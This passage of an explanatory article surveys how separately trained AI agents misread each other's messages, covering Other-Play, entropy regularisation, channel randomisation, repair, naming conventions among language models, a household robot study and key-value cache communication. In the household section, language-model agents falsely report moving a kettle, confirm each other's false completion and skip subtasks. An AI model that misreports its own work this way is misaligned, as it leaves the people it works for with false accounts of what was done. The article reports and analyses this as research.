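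A little joint training greatly improved the new pair's accuracy, which reached 53.3% after two epochs (passes through the training data), while the original pair still scored 82.0%. After 15 epochs, the new pair scored 75.4% and the original pair 77.7%. At this stage, accuracy with the new receiver rose sharply after the first exchange, which suggests that the sender recognised its partner from the reply and adjusted its code. After 100 epochs, the new pair had reached 84.2%, while the original pair had fallen to 71.2%.

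## How can a message be misread without any sign of error?

A silent misreading occurs when the receiver takes a message to mean something other than what it means in the sender's code, and neither agent has any sign of the error. When Pitzer and Mihai paired a trained sender with a receiver from another run, accuracy fell below chance, although every message arrived intact and the receiver answered each one.

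In the game of the two doors, suppose the parcel is behind the left-hand door and the sender's code for "left" is A. In a silent misreading, the sender sends A and the receiver gets A, but the receiver's code links A to the right-hand door, so it opens the wrong door even though both agents followed their codes correctly. This differs from noise, where the sender sends A but B arrives, and from a lost message, where nothing arrives. It also differs from lying, where the sender deliberately sends B to make the receiver open the wrong door, which agents with a shared reward have no reason to do.

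Engineers have begun to study the same problem in semantic communication, the design of transmission systems that preserve the meaning of data rather than every bit. *Semantic Communication* (2025) describes how a receiver can decode a message correctly and still misinterpret it because its codebook differs from the sender's. *Semantic Communication Through the Lens of Context-Dependent Channel Modeling* (2026) models a perfect physical channel, so all errors come from the relationship between messages, meanings and the two parties' contexts. Both works call such errors semantic noise. *Semantic Channel Theory* (2026) splits the total error into confusion within a shared vocabulary and errors from mismatched vocabularies.

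### Three states and six codes

In a game with three equally likely states, three messages and three acts, there are 3! = 6 perfect codes. A sender and a receiver train separately, and each ends up with one of the six at random. Of the 36 pairs of codes, some agree on all three states, some on only one, and the rest on none. Two codes can't agree on exactly two states, because the third would then have to match as well.

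| Agreement between the codes | Combinations | Probability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three states | 6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| One state | 18 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| No state | 12 | 1/3 | 0 |

The average success rate is 1/6 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, which is what the receiver would achieve by guessing.

The receiver has no sign that anything is wrong. Each symbol still arrives in a third of the rounds, as it did in training. When the receiver gets A, it still assigns a probability of 1 to one state. If the message is its only input, its network processes the same inputs at the same rates as before, so even monitoring every number inside the network would reveal nothing unusual. Only the reward or some other information about the true state could reveal the error, and agents often get neither after training.

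A mismatch is easier to notice when some states occur more often than others. Suppose three states occur in 60%, 30% and 10% of rounds. The receiver expects A for the first and B for the second, but the sender swaps them. Twenty messages will then contain about 6 As and 12 Bs. Each B is twice as probable under the swapped code as under the expected one, and each A is half as probable, so the evidence favors a swap by about 2⁶ = 64 to 1. However, the receiver would see the same counts if the sender used the expected code and the first two states had swapped frequencies.

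The order of messages can also reveal a misreading. If the states always follow the cycle 1, 2, 3, 1, a receiver that swaps two of them will see the cycle run backwards. But if the sender's code is shifted by one place, so that the receiver reads 1 as 2, 2 as 3 and 3 as 1, the cycle still runs in the right direction. A mismatch gives no sign of error when the receiver's false picture of the world follows the same rules as the real world.

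### How codes come to differ

The best-documented cause is training agents separately. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues found an agent that hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". There is no sign of the misreading when the hint arrives, but if the partner then plays a wrong card, both players see the team lose one of its three lives.

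Codes can also diverge when only one agent continues to learn. Pitzer and Mihai's sender, for example, lost about 11 percentage points of accuracy with its original receiver while training with a new one, and nothing in the original receiver changed to reflect the loss.

Agents can misunderstand each other when conditions change, even if both keep their codes. Vital, Sardinha and Melo (*Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, 2025) trained a sender to describe a photograph and a receiver to find it among many others. They then added random numbers to the image features that both agents used. With 4,096 candidates, accuracy fell from 0.97 to about 0.5, although every symbol arrived intact. The sender may have described a distorted target, and the receiver was comparing the message with distorted candidates, so the fall combines both effects.

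Changes in the channel cause related problems. *A Survey on Robust Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Semantic Communications* (2026) reports that encoders and decoders adapt to the type of channel used in training and can perform much worse on a different one. Training on a mixture of channels helps, but generally gives worse results than training on the channel the system will use.

Finally, agents may represent the same input differently. In *Semantic Channel Equalization Strategies for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Pannacci, Fiorellino and colleagues (2025) trained two systems to send images over a noisy radio channel. The systems differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made in training. When one system's decoder received vectors from the other's encoder, it could not recover a meaningful image. A person would notice this in the output,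 but the decoder cannot signal the error. A mismatch is harder to spot when the codes use a few discrete symbols, because a misread message still decodes to an ordinary state.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues developed Other-Play to stop agents from relying on arbitrary conventions. Self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), the expected reward of two policies that learn together. Other-Play instead maximises

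E_φ[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where φ is a symmetry of the task, chosen at random, and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after that relabelling. An agent must therefore do well with every relabelled version of its partner.

In a game with ten levers, two players each choose a lever without communicating and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and earn 1 with their own partners, but with a partner from another run they match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Other-Play agents choose the tenth lever because it is the only one they can tell apart from the others without a prior agreement. In the experiment, they earned 0.9 both with their own partners and with partners from other runs.

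In Hanabi, the five colours can be permuted in 5! = 120 ways without changing the game. At the start of each training episode, each agent gets its own random permutation, so a card that looks blue to one agent may look red to the other. The simulator translates their hints accordingly. If one agent used a hint of blue to mean "discard", its partner would see a different colour from episode to episode and could not learn the convention. The hint keeps its literal meaning because it still points to the same cards.

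Hu and colleagues tested two versions of an existing learning method with Other-Play added. In one version, agents also trained to predict whether each card was playable, discardable or unknown. The researchers trained 12 agents for each version, using four network designs and three random seeds. Every pairing played 10,000 games. The table gives average scores out of 25.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
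|---|---|---|
| Existing method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play hardly reduced the self-play score and greatly improved cross-play. Card prediction alone improved cross-play even more. Hu and colleagues suggest that predicting cards encourages agents to rely more on grounded information and confident predictions, and so less on private conventions.

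With Other-Play alone, agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with one another, but scores fell as the networks became more complex. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Permuting the colours does not change this convention, so Other-Play cannot prevent it. The method removes only conventions that depend on symmetries the designers have identified in advance.

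Hu and colleagues also tested two agents with 20 members of a board game club, who received no information about how either agent played. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent trained with both additions and 9.15 with a self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. When different people played the same deck with each agent, the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons, tied in two and lost in three. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in random seed, so its score with similar agents was a poor guide to its score with people.

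#### When symbols have no literal meaning

Hints in Hanabi have a literal meaning, but symbols in cheap talk do not. In the game with three states, any perfect code scores an average of 1/3 with randomly relabelled partners, the same as no communication, so Other-Play does not favor a perfect code over silence.

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) analyse in detail a game from *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. Alice can send "on" or "off" without losing points, or give up 3 points to show Bob the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Either player can also leave the game for a reward of 1 point.

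Two agents earn 10 every time if they use the same code for "on" and "off", and lose 10 every time if their codes are opposite. The average with a random partner is 0, which is worse than leaving, so a misread message can do more harm than no message. In the Other-Play solution, Alice gives up 3 of the reward to let Bob see the animal, which earns 10 − 3 = 7 with any partner trained in the same way. This replaces an arbitrary signal with an observation that both agents share.

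### Cross-play since 2025

Forkel and colleagues found a way to improve cross-play without listing symmetries. Their training objective adds a bonus of α times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which encourages the agent to keep several actions probable. A large bonus discourages agents from committing to one of several equally good conventions. Forkel and colleagues proved that if α is high enough, idealised training always leads to the same joint policy, which treats symmetric options alike. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate set of adjustable numbers for every history, so it does not directly cover neural networks. After training, agents choose their most probable action, which removes the randomness that the bonus introduced.

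The table shows their results in Hanabi. Each setting had four agents from separate runs, or five in the five-player game. The low setting was α = 0.01, and the high setting was α = 0.05 for up to four players and 0.08 for five.

| Players | Self-play, low α | Cross-play, low α | Self-play, high α | Cross-play, high α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
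| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With low α, agents scored above 24 with their own partners (self-play) in every version of the game, but almost nothing with strangers (cross-play) in the larger groups. A high self-play score therefore does not reveal a mismatch. High α removed most of the gap. Earlier specialised methods did less well in cross-play or lost more points in self-play. For example, *Off-Belief Learning* reports that Other-Play agents in the three-player game scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play, while the simplest agents trained by its own method, which use no conventions, scored 20.52 and 20.41.

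High entropy does not always lead to a good solution. If showing the animal in Alice and Bob's game reduces the reward by 8 instead of 3, showing it still earns 2, more than the 1 for leaving. But an α high enough to prevent arbitrary codes also makes Bob's guesses too random for Alice to rely on, so she leaves. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, Forkel and colleagues could close the gap only with an α so high that agents no longer learned effectively. In a game of pure cheap talk, a sender that treats all symbols alike must send each one equally often in every state, so its messages carry no information.

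These experiments mostly vary the random seed within a single program. Agents from different developers would also differ in many details of code, which could make coordination harder. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this with Other-Play in Yokai. They made 22 versions of the training program, which differed in features such as network type, learning schedule and initial weights, and trained eight agents with each. They discarded 11 versions that performed poorly in self-play. Agents from the remaining versions scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 with partners from other versions (4.75 to 4.94).

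Differences between seeds thus seem to be a reasonable stand-in for differences between programs, at least in this game. But one team wrote all the versions and chose what to vary, and all the agents used Other-Play. Developers who had not agreed on a training method would face a harder problem.

### Learning a stranger's code during an episode

Agents do not need a common code if each receiver learns its partner's code when they meet. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, trained agents to do this in a small game with three possible observations and five symbols. In the first three of an episode's five steps, a teacher and a student see the same observations one after another, and the teacher sends a symbol with each. The teacher then sees one of the observations alone and sends another symbol. In the last step, the student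 must say which observation the teacher saw.

The student could succeed by remembering which symbol went with which observation. Agents trained in the ordinary way instead stored a fixed code in their weights and ignored the demonstration. All six agents had perfect scores in self-play, but in 30 pairings of agents that had not trained together, they averaged 0.39, close to the 1/3 expected from guessing.

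Cope and Schoots tried two ways of preventing fixed codes. The first, channel permutation, shuffles the five symbols at the start of each training episode, so that, for example, every 2 the teacher sends during that episode reaches the student as a 5. The teacher can keep using the same code, but the student receives a different version of it in each episode and has to learn from the demonstration. Strangers trained this way averaged 0.96.

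The second, message mutation, replaces symbols at random during the demonstration. The teacher must notice the replacement and use the new symbol at the end. Cope and Schoots tested strangers on an unaltered channel. With a mutation probability of 0.3 in training, strangers averaged 0.98. With a probability of 1, they averaged only 0.49, because the channel had always supplied the code during training and the teachers had not learned to make their own.

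| Training | Student follows a random code | Teacher follows a random code | Success with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Channel permutation | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Message mutation, probability 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Message mutation, probability 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 |

In the second and third columns, 1 means that the agent perfectly followed a code the experimenters imposed. With permutation, only the student learned to adapt, which was enough because the teacher always used its own code.

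Both methods have drawbacks. Permutation took longer to train and needed more adjustment before it worked reliably. Mutation requires a training loss that refers explicitly to the demonstration, so designers must know when in an episode the agents establish their code. With either method, the demonstration takes up three of the five steps, and a larger set of observations would need a longer demonstration.

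Cope and Schoots point out that permuting all the symbols is a form of Other-Play, yet it led to successful communication here because teacher and student saw the same observations while the teacher sent its symbols. Without this demonstration, the student could only guess, since the symbols would be shuffled randomly in each episode. The agents learned to ground a new code in what both had just seen, rather than converging on a shared code before meeting.

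### Detecting a wrong code

Outside such a game, the receiver may get no demonstration, but it can sometimes compare a message with what it observes. Suppose it can check a tenth of the messages, and its code agrees with the sender's on one state out of three. It then misreads two thirds of the messages, so each message has a probability of 1/10 × 2/3 = 1/15 of producing a conflict. If the rounds are independent, the probability that no conflict appears in n messages is

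(14/15)ⁿ,

which is about 25% after 20 messages and 3% after 50. If the codes agree on no state, it is 12% after 20 messages and 0.5% after 50.

This calculation assumes that the receiver can check messages about every state equally well. If the receiver only observes the state on which the codes agree, it will never find a conflict.

Mistaken observations can also cause conflicts. If the receiver's own observation is wrong 5% of the time, a conflict appears in 1 message out of 200 even when the codes match, and there is a 22% chance of at least one conflict in 50 messages. A single conflict is therefore a reason to check further, but it doesn't prove that the code is wrong. Conflicts are about 13 times as frequent when the codes agree on only one state.

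Spare symbols can also reveal a mismatch. In Cope and Schoots's game, a one-to-one code for the three observations uses only three of the five symbols. If two agents choose their codes independently, the probability that both use the same three symbols is 1/10. Otherwise, at least one of the sender's symbols is new to the receiver. A receiver that treated unfamiliar symbols as a warning could catch most mismatches, but an ordinary network gives an answer regardless. This method fails if the sender has no spare symbols, or if the receiver has learned a meaning for every symbol, with the extra ones as synonyms.

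Finding a mismatch is easier than correcting it. To recover a whole code for three equally likely states, the receiver must check messages about two of them, and it can then infer the third by elimination. If it can check one message in ten, this takes 25 messages on average. With ten states, it must check messages about nine of them, which takes about 193. The receiver must also be able to change its interpretation, as Cope and Schoots's students learned to do.

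### Repairing noise and repairing codes

People often repair misunderstandings by asking for clarification. Nikolaus (2024), in *Emergent Communication with Conversational Repair*, let agents learn to do something similar. A sender described one of 256 objects in ten binary symbols, and the receiver had to choose between that object and another. The channel replaced some symbols with a special noise token. After each symbol, the receiver could send back one bit, which the sender could use when choosing the next symbol.

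Feedback improved accuracy at every level of noise. The advantage grew with the noise until the channel was replacing 70% of the symbols, and was smaller at 90%. Without noise, agents with and without feedback did equally well.

Nikolaus expected that the receiver might use its bit to report noise, but the bit had almost no correlation with noise. Early in a message, the receiver mostly repeated the sender's last symbol, which could serve as an acknowledgement. Its bits also varied with the properties of the two objects, so they may have helped the sender choose what to mention. When Nikolaus added a loss that encouraged receivers to report noise, the agents were less accurate on new objects than agents that had developed their own feedback, but more accurate than agents without feedback.

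This experiment did not test whether agents can repair a wrong code, because the agents trained together and the noise token was clearly visible. Repeating a symbol back cannot reveal a wrong code. If the sender uses A for the left door and the receiver links A to the right door, the receiver sends A back and the sender takes this as confirmation. The same thing happens if the receiver expresses its interpretation in its own code, because its symbol for the right door is also A.

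To detect a misreading, the agents need evidence that does not depend on the code in question. If the receiver points to the door it has chosen, or opens it where the sender can see, the sender can notice a mistake. Feedback in a second learned code may also be misread.

Vital and colleagues studied what they call implicit repair, in which the sender anticipates problems and adds redundant information. Their sender described photographs in ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20. In some training runs, the channel masked half of the symbols on average. The sender received feedback only on whether the receiver had chosen correctly, not on which symbols were missing.

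Vital and colleagues had agents use messages to pick the right photograph from 4,096 candidates. With half the symbols masked, agents trained with masking chose correctly 68% of the time, compared with 6% for agents trained on a perfect channel. Without masking, both reached 97%. Training with masking had evidently made the messages redundant, since much of their information survived the loss of several symbols. But it gave no advantage when the researchers added noise to the images instead, so the agents had learned to cope with a specific kind of error.

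Redundancy doesn't protect against a mismatch between the sender's and receiver's codes. Suppose the sender in the game of the two doors sends its symbol three times, and noise independently flips each copy with a probability of 10%. If the receiver shares the sender's code and goes by the majority, its error rate falls from 10% to 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. If the receiver has the opposite code, it opens the right door only when noise makes it read the wrong symbol, so repetition lowers its success rate from 10% to 2.8%.

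Correcting a wrong code requires examples that link the two codes. Pannacci and colleagues gave both image systems the same images and trained a converter to turn the sender's vectors into the vectors the receiver would have produced. A small network with 6,416 weights worked well with only a few shared images. A single matrix with about 85 million weights needed many more images but did best in heavy noise.

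They also tested a method that needs no trained converter. The two sides agree on an ordered list of images, and each encodes the images privately. The sender describes a new image with numbers that relate the image's vector to the sender's vectors for the listed images. The receiver uses these numbers and its own vectors for the same list to reconstruct the new image. With little noise on the channel, about 1,000 numbers were enough for a good reconstruction. Like Cope and Schoots's demonstration, the two methods rely on inputs that both sides have processed and know to be the same.

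### What redundancy and confirmation cost

How much redundancy limits communication depends on the channel's spare capacity. If a channel has just enough room for a message, sending everything twice takes twice as long or means leaving half of it out. Vital and colleagues' agents had ample room, because ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20 can carry 10 × log₂ 20 ≈ 43 bits, and identifying one of 4,096 photographs takes only 12. Redundancy still reduced accuracy when training was less demanding. Agents that had trained with only 16 candidates at a time reached 39% accuracy on a noiseless test channel if they had trained without noise, but 27% if they had trained with it.

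Confirming every message through a visible action is also slow, and in a task like Hanabi the action may itself be the mistake the agents need to avoid. But agents with a fixed code don't need to confirm every message. With three states, two confirmations about different states will expose any mismatch, if the agents can choose which states to test. If the states occur at random, three confirmations have a (1/3)³, or about 4%, chance of missing a mismatch between codes that agree on only one state. A structured code could need fewer confirmations than it has messages, because confirming the symbol for "red" once covers red objects of every shape. The agents have to repeat these confirmations whenever either has had further training, because its code may have changed.

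## Do language-model agents understand each other's messages?

Agents built on language models start with a shared code because they learned from overlapping collections of human text. One agent can send "the mug is on the kitchen table" and another can respond sensibly without joint training. Chen and colleagues call this a key distinction from emergent language. Two language models will hardly ever swap the meanings of "left" and "right", as separately trained agents in the two-door game often do with A and B.

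Agents that share a language can link the word "mug" to mugs in general, but they need observations to establish which mug the sender means, whether the sender has seen it and whether it is still there. A receiver can therefore take every word in its ordinary sense and still be wrong about the scene.

### Conventions among language models

Shared text also gives models common habits, which affect their choices where the language leaves several options open. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) examines this with a different naming game from the earlier one. In each round, two agents from a larger population each choose a name and succeed if the names match. Each agent's prompt lists the choices and payoffs from its earlier rounds. Populations of Llama-3-70B-Instruct agents settled on a common name under a range of settings.

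The language models chose M over Q, X over Y and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs for each pair, even though the reward did not depend on which name they chose. Agents without prior preferences should settle on each name in a pair equally often. The models chose F over J in only 24 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 27% of the time. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they favoured A before playing a single round, and the populations converged on it.

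Such preferences partly break the relabelling symmetry. Two separate populations that always settle on M will agree when they meet. If each settles on F with probability 0.6 and on J with probability 0.4, they will agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, hardly better than chance. The benefit is limited to models with the same preferences. The names in this game do not refer to anything, so agents can match each other's choices without linking any message to an object.

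### Two agents in a household

*Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) studies agents that do need to refer to objects. It uses PARTNR, a benchmark of simulated household tasks such as putting an apple on the kitchen counter and a book on a shelf. A four-legged robot and a humanoid start in different rooms, and a separate language-model planner controls each. Both can explore, open things and carry objects, but only the humanoid can clean, fill or pour things and switch appliances on and off.

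Each agent keeps a private record of the scene, a tree that branches from the house into rooms, furniture and objects. The agent adds what it observes to this record and cannot read its partner's. The simulator carries out every action reliably, so failures come from planning and coordination rather than errors in movement.

The experiment had three main conditions:

- Silent agents had no way to send messages.
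- With costed messages, an agent that sent a message gave up the chance to act on that turn.
- With free messages, an agent could attach a message to any action, and its partner's messages appeared automatically in its prompt.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also ran the last two conditions with a prompt that encouraged more messages. The table shows the results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An episode succeeds if the agents complete every part of the instruction. The conflict rate is the share of joint planning moments at which both agents chose the same action on the same target.

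| Condition | Success rate | Share of task completed | Conflict rate | Messages per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.706 | 0.755 | 0.941 | 0 |
| Costed messages | 0.529 | 0.716 | 0.015 | 3.76 |
| Costed, encouraged | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.000 | 4.18 |
| Free messages | 0.412 | 0.520 | 0.224 | 13.35 |
| Free, encouraged | 0.392 | 0.410 | 0.014 | 19.15 |

Messages that took time almost eliminated conflict, yet the success rate fell from 0.706 to 0.529. The time spent on messages can't be the main reason, because agents did even worse when messages took no time. Silent agents nearly always duplicated each other's choices and still completed most tasks. Duplication may have done little harm because each episode allowed 10,000 simulator steps, and a second agent working on the same job may even have been a useful backup. A low conflict rate is therefore poor evidence that agents understand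 each other.

Two other models showed the same pattern. With costed messages, Claude 3.5 Haiku's success rate fell by 0.368 and its conflict rate by 0.602. Mistral Large's success rate fell by 0.050 and its conflict rate by 0.405.

The statistics need some caution. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report p < 0.01 for the loss of success across the models, but Mistral Large lost only 4 successes in 80 episodes. Even if no other outcome changed, an exact two-sided test on four changes would give p = 0.125. The number of episodes behind the Sonnet results is also unclear. They describe 80 paired episodes, but all five success rates in the table match fractions of 51 and none matches a fraction of 80. With 51 episodes, successes would have fallen from 36 (0.706) to 27 (0.529).

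### Measuring whether the agents' records agree

To find out why messages did not help, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür compared the two agents' records. Let V₀(t) and V₁(t) be the sets of things that each agent has observed by step t. Their observation overlap is the number of things in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

OC(t) = |V₀(t) ∩ V₁(t)| ÷ |V₀(t) ∪ V₁(t)|.

An agent's belief set, Bᵢ(t), contains everything it has observed plus everything its partner has mentioned to it. The belief overlap has the same form:

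BC(t) = |B₀(t) ∩ B₁(t)| ÷ |B₀(t) ∪ B₁(t)|.

The difference, BC − OC, measures how much messages add to the agreement that comes from exploring the same places. It is zero for silent agents.

Suppose the robot has seen the kitchen, a counter and an apple, while the humanoid has seen the kitchen and a sofa. Their belief sets share one thing out of four, so OC = 0.25. If the robot mentions the counter and the apple, the sets share three things out of four, and the difference is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5. If the robot instead mentions a lamp and a backpack that neither has seen, these enter only the humanoid's belief set, so the two sets share one thing out of six and the difference is about −0.08.

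The next table gives the values for Sonnet at the end of the episodes. The last column leaves out ungrounded references, which are mentions of things neither agent had observed.

| Condition | Observation overlap | Belief overlap | Difference, all mentions | Difference without ungrounded references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Costed messages | 0.67 | 0.51 | −0.15 | +0.19 |
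| Costed, encouraged | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.15 | +0.17 |
| Free messages | 0.65 | 0.61 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| Free, encouraged | 0.75 | 0.63 | −0.07 | +0.12 |

(In their text, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür give −0.10 for costed messages with encouragement, but the two overlaps in the table support −0.15.)

Ungrounded references made up 60% to 69% of all mentions. When sending a message carried a penalty, 337 of 511 mentions were ungrounded, and just 59 referred to something only the sender had seen. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that grounded messages make the agents' beliefs more alike and that ungrounded ones cancel this gain.

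The change from −0.15 to +0.19 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second figure can't be negative by definition. If agents mention only things that at least one of them has seen, their messages add nothing to the combined set and can only increase what the two belief sets share. The size of the gain is still informative. With costed messages, the overlap rises from 0.67 to 0.86, which is below the 0.92 that silent agents reached by looking for themselves.

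The measure also counts every mention as a belief. If an agent says "I will look for the lamp" before anyone has seen the lamp, it hasn't made a mistake, but the lamp still enters its partner's belief set. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür acknowledge that ungrounded references include such forecasts as well as hallucinations. A shared mistake can also count as agreement. If the humanoid in the example replies by naming the lamp and the backpack, both belief sets contain them, and the overlap rises from 1/6 to 1/2.

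The main analysis undercounted mentions because it searched messages for the simulator's identifiers, such as "counter_68", and missed ordinary phrases such as "the lamp". In a sample of 60 messages, the search found 63 mentions and another language model found 206, which raised the ungrounded share of mentions from 67% to 82%. The search caught 73% of the mentions in costed messages but only 15% in free ones, so the figures for free messages are the least certain.

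Another measure shows whether agents choose to mention what their partner doesn't know. It is the share of mentioned things that are new to the receiver, minus the share of everything the sender has seen that is new to the receiver. The result was −0.085 for costed messages and −0.232 for free ones, so agents favored things their partner already knew. For status reports alone, it was +0.001 with costed messages and −0.194 with free ones, because agents with free messages kept repeating almost identical updates.

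### A task that both agents treated as complete

In one episode with free messages, a false statement spread. The agents had to move an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, then put all three on a chair in the dining room. Silent agents had completed 83% of this task.

1. At step 1, the robot reported that it had moved the kettle to the entryway. It had not. The humanoid reported that it couldn't find the kettle and would keep looking.
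2. At step 2, the humanoid confirmed that the kettle was in place and turned to the lamp. The robot now reported that it couldn't move the kettle because it didn't know where it was.
3. At step 3, the humanoid "corrected" the robot by repeating that this part of the task was complete. After further exchanges, the robot accepted this.
4. At step 8, both reported that they couldn't find the lamp and suggested skipping it. They later skipped the backpack as well.
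5. At step 13, the robot reported that the entryway contained only the kettle "that was moved there in Phase 1".
6. At step 405, the humanoid reported that it had picked up the kettle, and at step 764 that it was placing it on the chair.

The agents sent 34 messages, used up their budget and completed none of the task. According to Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, the simulator contained no kettle at any point in the episode. But silent agents completed 83% of the task, which is hard to reconcile with a missing kettle, since two of the three objects would normally account for only two thirds of it.

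The humanoid understood "complete" in its ordinary English sense, but the statement was false. There were also signs of error, because the humanoid had just failed to find the kettle and the robot contradicted its own report one step later. This was therefore not strictly a silent misreading. The agents gave more weight to an earlier message than to what they had observed. The overlap measures largely miss this failure because they record which objects agents mention, not what agents claim has happened to those objects.

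In another episode, where messages carried a penalty, the agents had to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. The robot placed the pineapple on a counter, reported which counter it was and sent the exact command for placing the food beside it. The pair completed the whole task, while silent agents completed a third of it. Yet the analysis counted two of the four things in the robot's message as unseen by either agent. At least one of these must have been the pineapple, the counter or the kitchen, even though the robot had just placed the pineapple there. The analysis may therefore have classed some references as ungrounded because records were out of date.

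### When text helps

Other experiments found that dialogue helps. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür name four systems for embodied language-model agents (CoELA, RoCo, MindAgent and Cooperative Tree Search) whose developers report more success when the agents communicate. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür describe the tasks in these studies as simplified or stylised, and note that none of the studies measured whether the agents' pictures of the world agreed.

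Exchanging text also helps agents answer questions. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, arranged copies of one model in a chain of planner, critic, refiner and solver. With the small model Qwen3-4B, a chain that exchanged text answered 65.3% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 47.7% for a single agent. The chain also produced nearly twice as much text as the single agent, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. Every agent in the chain could read the question, so they all had the text that a phrase such as "the patient" referred to. The household agents had no shared text about the objects that only one of them had seen.

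The three models in the household study date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. A newer model might make fewer false reports or check them more often, so the loss could be smaller. The agents also had no training in using dialogue for these tasks. The study shows that a shared language is not enough for reliable reference, but it doesn't show that language-model agents in general do better without communicating.

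### Passing internal vectors instead of text

A model computes much more than the words it produces, so several systems let agents exchange internal vectors. They usually exchange the key-value cache, which stores a key and a value for every token, or piece of text, at every layer of the network. A model uses this cache to attend to earlier text without processing it again.

In the system that Zou and colleagues call LatentMAS, an agent does not write out its reasoning. It feeds the vector from its last layer back in as its next input, typically for 40 to 80 steps. Last-layer vectors differ in form from the vectors that the network expects as input, so the system multiplies them by a matrix Wₐ. Up to a scaling factor, this matrix minimises

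‖W(out)Wₐ − W(in)‖²,

where W(in) and W(out) contain the model's input and output vectors for its vocabulary. The next agent then puts the sender's whole cache in front of its own.

No training is necessary because all the agents are copies of one model. Zou and colleagues prove that the receiver computes the same output from the cache as it would by processing the sender's inputs and internal steps itself. The proof does not show whether the sender's reasoning is correct.

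Zou and colleagues report that agents in a chain gained an average of 14.6% over a single agent and 2.8% over agents communicating in text. These seem to be relative gains, since the average gains in the 24 comparisons they list for chains of Qwen3 models are about 7.7 and 1.5 percentage points. The clearer advantage over text is efficiency, since the agents produced 71% fewer tokens and ran about four times as fast.

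#### Converting vectors between different models

Different models store different vectors for the same text. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a converter for each pair. Both models read the same question, and the system then combines their caches:

1. It matches tokens. If the models divide the text differently, it pairs each of the receiver's tokens with the sender's token that covers most of the same characters.
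2. It matches layers from the end, pairing last with last, second-to-last with second-to-last, and so on.
3. A small network, the fuser, takes the caches of both models at a matched layer and computes a correction to the receiver's cache. In symbols, the new cache at layer n is Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, Sₙ), where Cₙ is the receiver's cache, Sₙ the sender's matching cache and Fₙ the fuser.
4. A learned gate decides for each layer whether to apply the correction.

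Training adjusts only the fuser and its gates, using the receiver's errors in predicting the text of 500,000 example answers. The main receiver was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, its average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 48.0% with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, and to 42.6% when that sender used text instead. With two other senders, its accuracy was 4.2 and 3.1 percentage points higher than with text.

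The comparison gave the cache an advantage because, when using text, the sender was allowed only one sentence of background knowledge and was told not to give the answer, whereas its cache could carry information about the answer.

A control experiment also casts doubt on how much of the gain came from the partner. When Fu and colleagues used a second copy of the receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, as the sender, average accuracy reached 46.4%. The copy thus provided about 9.5 of the 11 points, and using a different model added only 1.5. In another test, they replaced the receiver's own cache with the converted one instead of correcting it, and accuracy fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The receiver evidently couldn't use the converted vectors by themselves.

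Fu and colleagues also describe an accounting question that the receiver answered correctly alone but got wrong after receiving either text or a cache. They attribute this to wrong information from the sender. When the message consists of vectors, an error in converting them could also lead to a wrong answer, so the answer alone isn't enough to tell whether the sender was mistaken or its message was misread.

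### Does the receiver use the content of the vectors?

Higher accuracy does not show that a receiver used what the sender computed about the question. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this in LatentMAS by replacing the sender's message with one of similar length about a different question. Let U(right), U(other) and U(none) be the receiver's accuracy with the right message, the replacement and no message. Then

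U(right) − U(none) = [U(other) − U(none)] + [U(right) − U(other)].

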